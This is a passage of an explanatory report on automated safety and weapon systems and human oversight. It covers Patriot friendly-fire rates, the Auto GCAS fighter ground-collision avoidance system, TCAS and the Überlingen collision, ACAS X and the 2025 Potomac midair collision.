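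Two of Patriot's 11 engagements shot down friendly aircraft, so almost one in five was a mistake. Measured against about 41,000 sorties, the rate was one in 20,500, which a tester might have considered very good. The number of wrong classifications may have been higher, since crews could have caught some before firing.

Each sortie also gave more than one opportunity for error. There were about 60 Patriot units in the theatre, and the board estimates that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If all 60 units had observed every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million sightings, and even an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false alarms.

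By the same arithmetic, a missing IFF reply was weak evidence that a target was a missile. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer and that a missile never answers. Silence then cuts the odds that the target is friendly by a factor of 20, so odds of 4,600 to 1 fall only to 230 to 1. The flight-profile criteria would have to overcome those remaining odds, and broad criteria can't. The one-in-20 rate is hypothetical, but the board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

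Alarms for anti-radiation missiles may have been even less likely to be real. The board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with such a weapon. If there was none, every anti-radiation alarm in the war was false, even if the computer rarely made mistakes.

### Can a crew supervise the machine by watching it?

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The figures for Iraq support his description. Sixty units over 30 days make 1,800 unit-days, so with nine missiles the average unit would have waited 200 days for one.

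The Army Research Laboratory gave the question to Hawley, who says the shootdowns had not surprised him. He thinks supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating one by hand, but the Army had treated it as whatever work the machine left over. Patriot's software handles clear cases but is "brittle" in unusual or ambiguous ones. It leaves those to people, who can handle them if they have the time and expertise. Because such cases are rare, the crew spends most of its time watching a machine that is nearly always right, and in 2003 both training and commanders encouraged crews to trust it.

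Attention alone would not have solved the problem, because in Hawley's account a supervisor sees the situation through the computer, which displays its conclusions. Someone who stares at an anti-radiation symbol for a minute learns no more about the object than someone who glances at it. To overrule the machine, a crew needs evidence from elsewhere, such as another radar or a list of returning flights, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had very little. The crew also needs a way to act on a doubt without shutting down its defence against everything else, which automatic mode scarcely offered.

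Two shootdowns are not enough to establish how often supervision fails. Nobody has published how many false tracks Patriot crews recognised and let pass during the same 30 days, so it is impossible to say whether these crews were typical. Hawley's case is stronger because he had warned the Army 11 years earlier and because his explanation fits both accidents.

One reply is that the remedy is better criteria, identification and training, so that the crew seldom has to correct the system's mistakes. The British inquiry's findings largely support this. Criteria written for Iraq's known weapons might have excluded the Tornado, and a working IFF certainly would have. ARI makes a similar argument about automated weapons in general, calling their risks "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field,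 so the military should have to certify the design before it awards a contract.

This reply works better for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. For the F/A-18, tighter criteria might have rejected the false track, but interference can produce a convincing one, and IFF cannot help when the computer is tracking a missile that doesn't exist. A control that let the director prepare the launchers without also permitting them to fire could still have stopped the error. That is also a design change, but its purpose is to give people a usable decision, which Hawley thought automatic mode lacked.

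The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the links between air-defence systems and creating safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. It also called for "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. This last recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because the board expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, which would give operators more decisions to make and less time for each. Going back to semi-automatic mode for everything would not work, since ballistic missiles were the reason crews had stopped using it.

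### What changed, and whether it worked

The first change, the standby order, failed within 11 days. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a challenge-and-response check of the Tornado's IFF after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence said work on these and the inquiry's other recommendations was under way.

The American record is harder to follow. The Army commissioned Hawley's study, and the Pentagon planned to gradually replace Patriot's parts and software with those of a newer system, MEADS. With three radars covering all directions and better links to other units, MEADS was supposed to give crews a much fuller picture of the airspace by about 2015. The Army never completed that move, and it was still using Patriot in 2026.

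It did keep changing Patriot's software. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes a trial of one new version at White Sands Missile Range from May 2012 to January 2013. The trial ended after a second round of regression tests, which check that changes have not broken anything. Trials like this can find faults, but they can hardly establish that friendly fire has become rarer. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 41,000 sorties, testers would need about 123,000 friendly sorties without a mistake. Only a simulator can supply that many, and it will reproduce only the failures its designers thought to include. If they assumed that a Tornado's IFF always works, the simulator would not have revealed the problem of 2003.

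### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Patriot batteries again operated near large numbers of friendly aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged. It attributes only three to friendly fire, all F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait on 2 March. All six crew members survived.

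At first this looked like another failure of ground-based defences. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake, but did not name a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that, a day later, people familiar with the incident told reporters that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports a claim by Iranian pilots, broadcast on state television in June, that their raid into Kuwait had confused the fighter's pilot.

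In the next known case, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The US military's preliminary assessment blames "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026).

No Patriot battery is therefore publicly known to have shot down an American aircraft in this war. That is encouraging, but weak evidence that the changes since 2003 worked. At the old rate of two losses in 41,000 sorties, a war with the same number of sorties would have about a one-in-seven chance of passing without any such loss. The Congressional Research Service also lists only American aircraft and warns that its count may change. It is not publicly known how often Patriot crews used automatic mode, so it is unclear whether better software, closer human control or luck made the difference.

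Patriot apparently did harm civilians. An explosion before dawn on 9 March damaged homes in the Mahazza neighbourhood of Bahrain. The Bahraini government said 32 people were injured, and the Bahraini and US governments blamed an Iranian drone. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) studied a video of the launch and images of the damage for *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*. They concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, and they think its explosion at low altitude caused most of the damage. Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

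The interceptor in the video flew much lower than one launched just before it. As with the *Jarrett*'s gun, criteria for choosing targets could not have prevented the damage, even if the target was a real drone. A minimum height for interceptions over a town would reduce that danger but let some low-flying drones through. It is not publicly known whether the battery had such a limit or was in automatic mode.

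## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 and F-35 fighters is far more restricted than a ship's gun or a Patriot battery. It may perform one manoeuvre, and only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) spent nearly three decades developing it, and the US Air Force put it into service on the F-16 in late 2014.

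### Why warnings did not solve the problem

Pilots use the term "controlled flight into terrain" for accidents in which someone flies a working aircraft into the ground without noticing the danger in time. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), an Air Force news article, reports 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these accidents account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses but 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The share of deaths is probably so much higher because pilots who don't notice the ground have no reason to eject, whereas those whose engines fail usually know it and can eject.

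Some of these pilots are concentrating on a target, and others have lost track of which way is up. Pilots can also faint in a hard turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain. The resulting incapacitation lasts 28 seconds, according to research cited in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025). A jet descending at 100 metres per second would lose 2.8 kilometres of height in that time.

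Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that an unconscious or disoriented pilot cannot respond to a warning, and that a conscious one may miss it or make the wrong escape manoeuvre. It adds that warnings are prone to false alarms, which reduce pilots' trust in them. The F-35's warning-only system, used before Auto GCAS, sometimes failed to help severely disoriented pilots, according to *Lockheed Martin to develop avionics software that enhances safety* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019). A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), finds that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that go off too readily.

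A warning system has to sound the alarm early enough for the pilot to react, so it can hardly avoid also warning an alert pilot who was going to pull up two seconds later. A system that flies the recovery itself doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time and can wait longer before acting.

### Predicting the escape

*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a presentation by Skoog, the NASA manager of the test project, describes the algorithm. The software first predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The predicted path includes a short delay in which the aircraft carries on as before, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull (which makes the pilot feel five times heavier than normal) and a straight climb away from danger. The calculation allows for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

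The software then works out the shape of the ground from a digital map of terrain heights carried on the aircraft. It scans a fan-shaped or circular area of the map and keeps only the highest point in each band of distance from the aircraft. This produces a terrain profile in which a hill at the edge of the scan is treated as if it were directly ahead. The simplification is cautious, but a scan that is too wide would cause needless pull-ups in a valley.

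The software continuously compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain profile, allowing for uncertainty in both. The recovery begins the instant the path touches the profile, according to Thuloweit's Air Force article *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The autopilot abruptly rolls the jet upright and holds a nominal 5-g pull until the jet is on course to clear the ground.

The calculation assumes no help from the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted while following an instructor in another F-16 during an exercise over the south-western United States. The instructor radioed "recover" several times, but the student heard the call only on waking. By then the system had begun to roll the aircraft upright, and the student added to its pull-up. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* explains that the recovery started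 higher than usual because the engine was in full afterburner. The software assumed that the throttle would stay there and the pilot would stay unconscious.

A conscious pilot keeps a good deal of control. Pilots can override a recovery or switch the system off, and they routinely check that it is on before take-off. Two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects information onto glass in front of the pilot, move together as a recovery approaches. The easiest way to prevent the recovery is to pull up before it starts. A disoriented pilot can also request a recovery. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35 version prompts the pilot first and takes over if there is no response.

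### Why the trigger is a time

Earlier collision-avoidance efforts used distance above the ground as their measure. Skoog prefers time, because the height an aircraft needs to recover depends heavily on its speed and angle of dive. For an aircraft that already has its wings level, holds a constant speed and pulls 5 g at once, the height lost before it stops descending is

*(V² / 9.81) × ln((5 − cos γ) / 4)*

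where *V* is the speed in metres per second and *γ* is the dive angle. Real recoveries take more height, since the aircraft may first have to roll and the pull takes a moment to build up.

| Speed and dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Height lost by waiting one more second |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s, 10° | 15 m | 35 m |
| 200 m/s, 30° | 134 m | 100 m |
| 200 m/s, 60° | 480 m | 173 m |
| 300 m/s, 60° | 1,080 m | 260 m |

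A rule to pull up at 500 metres would be far too late for the last dive, and it would prevent a pilot from making the first one at low level. All four dives can be compared by what engineers call the available reaction time, the seconds left before even a perfect recovery would fail.

The developers measured when pilots pull up for themselves to find out how long the system should wait. In flights described by Lyons and colleagues, pilots flew towards terrain and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers used these flights to work out the earliest moment at which an automatic recovery would not annoy the pilot. The automatic recovery has to begin between that moment and the last one at which it can still clear the ground, an interval called the "nuisance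 budget".

That interval is short. According to LeClair and colleagues, US Air Force testers treat a dive that leaves more than 8 seconds as routine, less than 4 as medium risk, and less than 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the testers require a well-tested automatic recovery system that they trust. Skoog's team planned to approach the 1.5-second limit gradually. The first dives at a mountain would leave at least 4 seconds, and later ones 3, 2 and finally 1.5, unless the crew became uncomfortable sooner.

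### Why preventing collisions comes last

Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but there are good reasons to rank it last.

Avoiding harm comes first because the system is connected to the controls on every flight, and hardly any flight needs it. A fault that commanded a 5 g pull-up underneath another aircraft could kill people who had been in no danger. Skoog therefore permits a manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Altunkaya and Özkol break this down into conditions: the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the airframe or lead to uncontrollable flight, and the pilot must be able to intervene. LeClair and colleagues draw the same lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes after automatic software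 pushed the nose down. They argue that the makers of a safety system must consider the accidents it might cause as well as show that it prevents accidents.

Avoiding interference comes before preventing collisions, partly because an automatic climb can disrupt a mission, for example by exposing a fighter that is flying low to hide from radar. Pilots may also switch off a system that interferes too often. Suppose a system would prevent 98 per cent of collisions but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on half their flights. If those flights are as dangerous as the rest, it prevents 49 per cent. A system that intervenes less readily and stops only 90 per cent, but that pilots always leave on, prevents far more. Interviews with 15 test pilots by Lyons and colleagues support this reasoning, because the pilots' trust depended above all on the absence of false alarms. Squadron pilots might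 have answered differently, though they have at least as much reason to dislike interruptions.

LeClair and colleagues have similar priorities for light aircraft. They would accept up to one failure to clear the ground per 1,000 flight hours, but in cruising flight they would accept no more than one faulty activation that creates a danger of collision per 100,000 hours.

### The argument for waiting

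Auto GCAS needs no additional sensors, so it has no direct way to tell whether the pilot is conscious. A pilot attacking a ground target and a pilot who has fainted may follow the same path for most of a dive, until the first one pulls up near the end. The longer the dive continues, the more likely it is that the pilot can't pull up. Plenty of competent pilots would still be diving on purpose with 5 seconds left, but hardly any who could pull up would still be diving with less than 1.5 seconds left.

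Waiting this long works only with a hard pull, since a gentle recovery has to start sooner. Altunkaya and Özkol's formal definition of a nuisance-free recovery includes both requirements. The aircraft's closest approach to the ground must exactly equal a preset buffer, and at least one control must stay at its permitted limit until that point. The test pilots studied by Lyons and colleagues also liked the manoeuvre because it was the recovery they had learned to fly.

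This leaves a smaller margin for error. If the map shows flat ground 50 metres lower than it really is, a jet in the table's 30-degree dive has half a second less than the software calculates. In the 10-degree dive it has 1.4 seconds less, which could use up the whole margin. A designer could raise the entire map by 50 metres as a precaution, but then the system would pull up 1.4 seconds earlier in the 10-degree dive, and pilots could no longer fly below 50 metres. The extra margin would cause most trouble in low, shallow flight, where pilots have most reason to object.

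The ranking determines how the system should respond to differences in data quality. It keeps its margins small and acts late when the data are good, but it should not act when they are bad, because nobody can be reasonably sure that a manoeuvre would help. LeClair and colleagues recommend that the system go into standby whenever position, altitude or airspeed becomes too inaccurate. The designers have chosen to let the system miss some interventions rather than widen the margins and pull up sooner, which would be the natural response to poor data if preventing collisions came first.

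A recovery at the last moment leaves no time for a second attempt, but an earlier automatic recovery would bring back the false alarms that made pilots disable warnings. Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots may come to rely on the system and fly more aggressively. The chevrons could make this easier by showing pilots how close to the ground they can go. Lyons and colleagues offer this as a possibility, not something they observed. If normal flying did change in this way, acting late would no longer keep the system from interfering with it.

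### Tests and rescues

The developers flight-tested the system extensively before it entered service. Skoog reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years on an experimental F-16, which the system saved from a crash in 1995. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* adds over 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours from the later test programme. On that programme's final flight, a Lockheed engineer aboard saw "dirt being kicked up off of the desert floor", with no nuisance activations. The engineer had worked on the design since 1989 and was not a neutral observer, but a nuisance activation would have been hard to miss because the system pulls 5 g.

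These flights are strong evidence that the system pulls up when it should, but they provide much less evidence about rare harmful faults. Even if none occurred in 141 hours, that could not establish a rate as low as one in 100,000.

The number of rescues has risen steadily. In 2016, Thuloweit's article reported four pilots saved, and Altunkaya and Özkol cite eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin now counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, one of which carried two people. The head of its Israeli branch repeated those figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Altunkaya and Özkol also cite an earlier forecast that nine pilots and 11 aircraft would be saved over the F-16's entire remaining service.

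Counting a rescue means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The student in the 2016 incident regained consciousness and pulled back on the stick, and nobody can prove how the dive would have ended without the automatic roll. The total number of rescues is still plausible. The Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions in the 13 years before the system existed, or 2.6 a year, and the system has been credited with about one rescue a year since 2014. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the size of the fleet and the amount of flying changed and the Air Force did not equip every F-16 at once.

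The rescues alone don't give a success rate, which also depends on how many equipped jets hit the ground anyway. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths in such accidents matches a design target, not a measurement from service. Lyons and colleagues describe that target as preventing up to 98 per cent of historical incidents. All the rescues in Lockheed Martin's count involved F-16s. For the F-35, the company quotes a forecast of more than 26 prevented collisions over the life of the fleet.

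### Crashes it cannot prevent

Many pilots died because their aircraft lacked the system. In 2001 an F-16 from the test squadron that later worked on Auto GCAS hit the ground, killing Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer. The squadron's commander said in 2016 that an automatic pull-up could have saved them. Skoog counted seven preventable crashes, with five deaths, between the start of the fighter project and the presentation. These crashes are a fair objection to the long development, but a system that pilots had learned to switch off would not have saved those crews either.

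Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 while still waiting for Auto GCAS. Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese military then wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work on the system. The Americans released new flight software for joint testing in July. Whether Auto GCAS would have saved the jet depends on why it crashed.

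Even when the system is aboard, it cannot prevent some other accidents. It needs an aircraft that can still fly the recovery, so it is no remedy for a failure like the one in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024), where an F-16 partially lost power and came down in a field. Nor can it avoid a mast or a ship, which a map of ground heights won't show. LeClair and colleagues also mention an interlock that disables the system when the landing gear is down, even if the pilot is about to fly into a hill. This bound is deliberate, presumably because a normal landing looks much like the start of a crash.

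### Other aircraft and other collisions

More fighters are getting the system. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel's Defence Ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install it in F-16s. The US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. These jets are relatively easy to adapt because a computer already moves their control surfaces. The laboratory chose such aircraft for its early work because it could add most of the system as software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

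Ground collision avoidance is harder in slower aircraft, because they can't pull as many g. Certified autopilots in civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g. In the table's 30-degree dive, a 2-g pull would take 513 metres instead of 134, so the recovery would have to begin much earlier and nuisance activations would return. One solution is to give the aircraft several escape routes, such as a turn to either side as well as a climb. The system can then wait until the last safe route is about to become unsafe. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, developed and flight-tested this approach for the US Air Force. Unlike the F-16 version, this system has to choose between routes, and testers have to check every one.

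LeClair and colleagues flew a light aircraft with an automatic system for 61 hours. The system avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Altunkaya and Özkol propose a design that does not use path prediction. It limits the aircraft's approach to the ground with a mathematical rule based on the aircraft's current state. The design recovered 849 of 850 simulated F-16 dives, but it has not been tested with a real map or real sensors.

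The developers have also built Auto ACAS, an automatic system designed to prevent collisions between fighters. Another aircraft is harder to avoid than a mountain because it moves, and avoiding it may send the fighter into the ground. The combined system, Auto ICAS, therefore accounts for both dangers. Lockheed Martin quotes a forecast that the air-collision and combined systems will save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years. The Air Force was testing the combined system in 2016, and AFRL later described it as close to entering operational use. The Israeli, Taiwanese and US Navy plans reported in 2026 are for the ground-collision system.

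## Collision avoidance between airliners

Two airliners on a collision course can still collide if both crews descend to avoid each other. Each crew therefore needs to know what the other will do, usually without time to ask. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which the United States has required on larger airliners since 1993, is designed to coordinate their responses. It gives the pilots instructions but, unlike Auto GCAS, doesn't fly the aircraft. It can only instruct them to climb, descend or keep their vertical speed within a limit.

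### From a warning to an instruction

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and most reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and repeated replies show how fast the distance is shrinking. The system then estimates

*time to closest approach = distance / closing speed*

and makes a similar calculation for the difference in height. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains in its booklet on TCAS II that the simple formula fails when two aircraft drift together slowly, because they can get very close while the calculated time is still long. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

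The first alert is a warning, "traffic, traffic", which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. Pilots may not manoeuvre on the warning alone. If the danger grows, an instruction such as "climb, climb" follows. The timing depends on height:

| Height of own aircraft | Warning | Instruction | Vertical separation sought | Height one aircraft can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft | 20 s | none | none | none |
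| 1,000–2,350 ft | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft | 210 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft | 340 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft | 460 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft | 590 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft | 710 ft |

The last column follows from the pilot response assumed in the design of TCAS. In that response, the pilot begins within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS later increases the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute, the pilot is assumed to react within 2.5 seconds.

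As with ground-collision warnings, alerting crews earlier would mean more needless alerts. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision-avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would produce too many needless alarms around busy airports, and that crews would stop believing the alarms.

### Why the two aircraft must agree

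At cruising height, two aircraft gain about 710 feet of vertical separation if one crew follows its collision-avoidance instruction and the other aircraft stays level, and about 1,420 feet if both crews follow their instructions. If both aircraft descend at the same rate, they gain none, however quickly the crews react. A pilot who departs from the instruction, even for a good reason, can therefore make things worse, because the other crew doesn't know about the change.

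Two TCAS computers coordinate their directions by radio. Each one predicts the result of climbing and of descending and, where possible, chooses a direction that keeps the aircraft from crossing each other's altitude. The first to identify a threat sends its choice to the other, which must take the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number switches. The number is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, but the directions end up compatible because both computers apply the same rule.

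Each second of delay also reduces the vertical separation gained by 25 feet at 1,500 feet per minute, so a crew that takes 15 seconds to check with a controller gains only 460 feet before closest approach instead of 710.

The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even counting some that it causes. That estimate depends on pilots responding to TCAS as its designers assumed.

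### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone aboard both. The two aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. Both had working TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

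| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller in Zurich starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot is already pushing the nose down |
| 34 | The captain switches off the autopilot and descends | |
| 33 | | A third pilot points out the "climb" instruction; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
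| 29 | | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not notice | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the aircraft keeps descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

When TCAS issued its instructions, the aircraft were 13.2 kilometres apart and closing at about 365 metres per second. At that speed they would cover the distance in 36 seconds, almost exactly the threshold for their height. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so TCAS instructed its crew to descend.

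The Boeing's crew descended on instructions from TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew descended on instructions from the controller. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so if either had stayed level, the other would have passed well beneath it.

The controller did not know that TCAS had instructed the Boeing's crew to descend. No automatic link was in use to send him TCAS instructions, and his radar did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to a delayed Airbus on another screen.

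The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from his display and cut off the main telephone lines. Another controller, in Karlsruhe, saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through.

The Tupolev's crew had conflicting guidance on whether to follow TCAS or air traffic control. Their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. International guidance let pilots use their best judgement, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The crew had trained on TCAS in theory and aboard a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator. The BFU believes they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller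 had not spoken first.

### The new rule and the new logic

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, later adopted this rule.

The controller is not part of the agreement between the two computers, so even a sensible order to one aircraft can undo it. One reasonable objection to the rule is that it makes pilots ignore a controller who may know about a third aircraft or have a better plan. The BFU also rejects pausing to clarify, since there may be too little time left afterwards. In its view, pilots should in principle have the final say, but they have no better basis for the decision than TCAS.

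Controllers already had to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre. That rule failed at Überlingen because the Boeing's crew did not report their manoeuvre until 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction. The copilot had been out of his seat and the radio frequency was busy. The new rule does not depend on the pilot's report.

Engineers also changed the logic for reversing an instruction. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, could already change a climb instruction to a descent and a descent instruction to a climb. At Überlingen, a reversal that sent the Boeing up and the Tupolev down could have helped. But version 7.0 required, among other things, that the aircraft being sent up already be more than 100 feet above the other. The two were descending at nearly the same altitude, so TCAS never reversed its instructions.

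The 100-foot condition was meant to limit reversals, because pilots would trust the instructions less if they changed often, and a crew that was slow to change direction could end up following the other aircraft. But it also prevented reversals when one crew obeyed its instruction and the other did the opposite. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the update, monitoring in Europe found a number of cases in which version 7.0 failed to reverse its instructions when converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other.

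Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, detects this kind of vertical chase and can reverse its instructions. This restores some of the flexibility that the earlier designers had removed, but the two computers still coordinate the change and may make only one reversal per encounter in response to a change in the aircraft's paths. The system now copes better when a crew doesn't follow its instructions, though pilots are still required to do so.

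The same update also simplified another instruction. Under version 7.0, TCAS could announce "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when a pilot needed only to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 announces "level off, level off", which often requires a larger change than necessary but is much harder to misunderstand.

### ACAS X and rules computed from costs

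TCAS II contains many hand-written special cases, and each repair adds more. Its successor, ACAS X, gets its logic from an optimisation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos described the approach in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). Designers write a model of how two aircraft may move over the next seconds, including its uncertainties. They then put a cost on a near collision and smaller costs on issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. For each situation, a computer works backwards from closest approach to find

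*expected cost of an action = its cost now + the average cost of what may follow*

and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation, looks it up and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an instruction carries a penalty of 10. If waiting another second would raise the chance of a near collision by 1 in 500, waiting adds an expected penalty of 20 points, so the system should issue the instruction now. If waiting would raise the chance by only 1 in 5,000, it adds an expected penalty of 2 points, so the system should wait. The real calculation also accounts for the option of acting later.

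The designers decide how many needless instructions they would accept to prevent one collision, and the optimisation turns that into thresholds for when the system acts, which designers used to set directly. The table is fixed before the flight, so testers can run it through millions of encounters, but they can't read it like a set of rules. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, keeps the vertical instructions used by TCAS II, so it can coordinate with aircraft that still carry the older system.

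ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns, which makes its tables larger. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early table, which cut the storage needed from about 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes. A network can give bad advice in situations its trainers never checked. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore used a mathematical solver to check whole ranges of inputs at once. They proved, for example, that one network would always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. They also found an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's.

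Correct individual answers do not guarantee a safe flight, because each turn changes the next situation. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) simulated the networks over whole encounters. They found collisions even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the networks' instructions and an intruder flying straight ahead. The result applies to the early networks, whereas the American industry standard for ACAS Xu, published in 2020, uses tables. The networks are now best known as a test problem for verification software.

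### Washington, 29 January 2025

An Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

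The PSA Airlines jet carried TCAS II. In the NTSB presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) reports that its crew received a warning about 20 seconds before the collision. No instruction followed, because TCAS II is designed to withhold all instructions from a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground. The pilots were not allowed to manoeuvre on the warning alone.

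The limit exists to reduce nuisance alerts. Aircraft near an airport fly close together on purpose, and an instruction to climb can make a crew abandon a safe landing.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the board's analysis of how other protections had failed by then. The tower had relied on helicopter crews to see airliners and keep clear of them. The helicopter's instructor told the controller twice that the jet was in sight, but the crew showed no awareness of the coming collision. When the controller told them to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the key words. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

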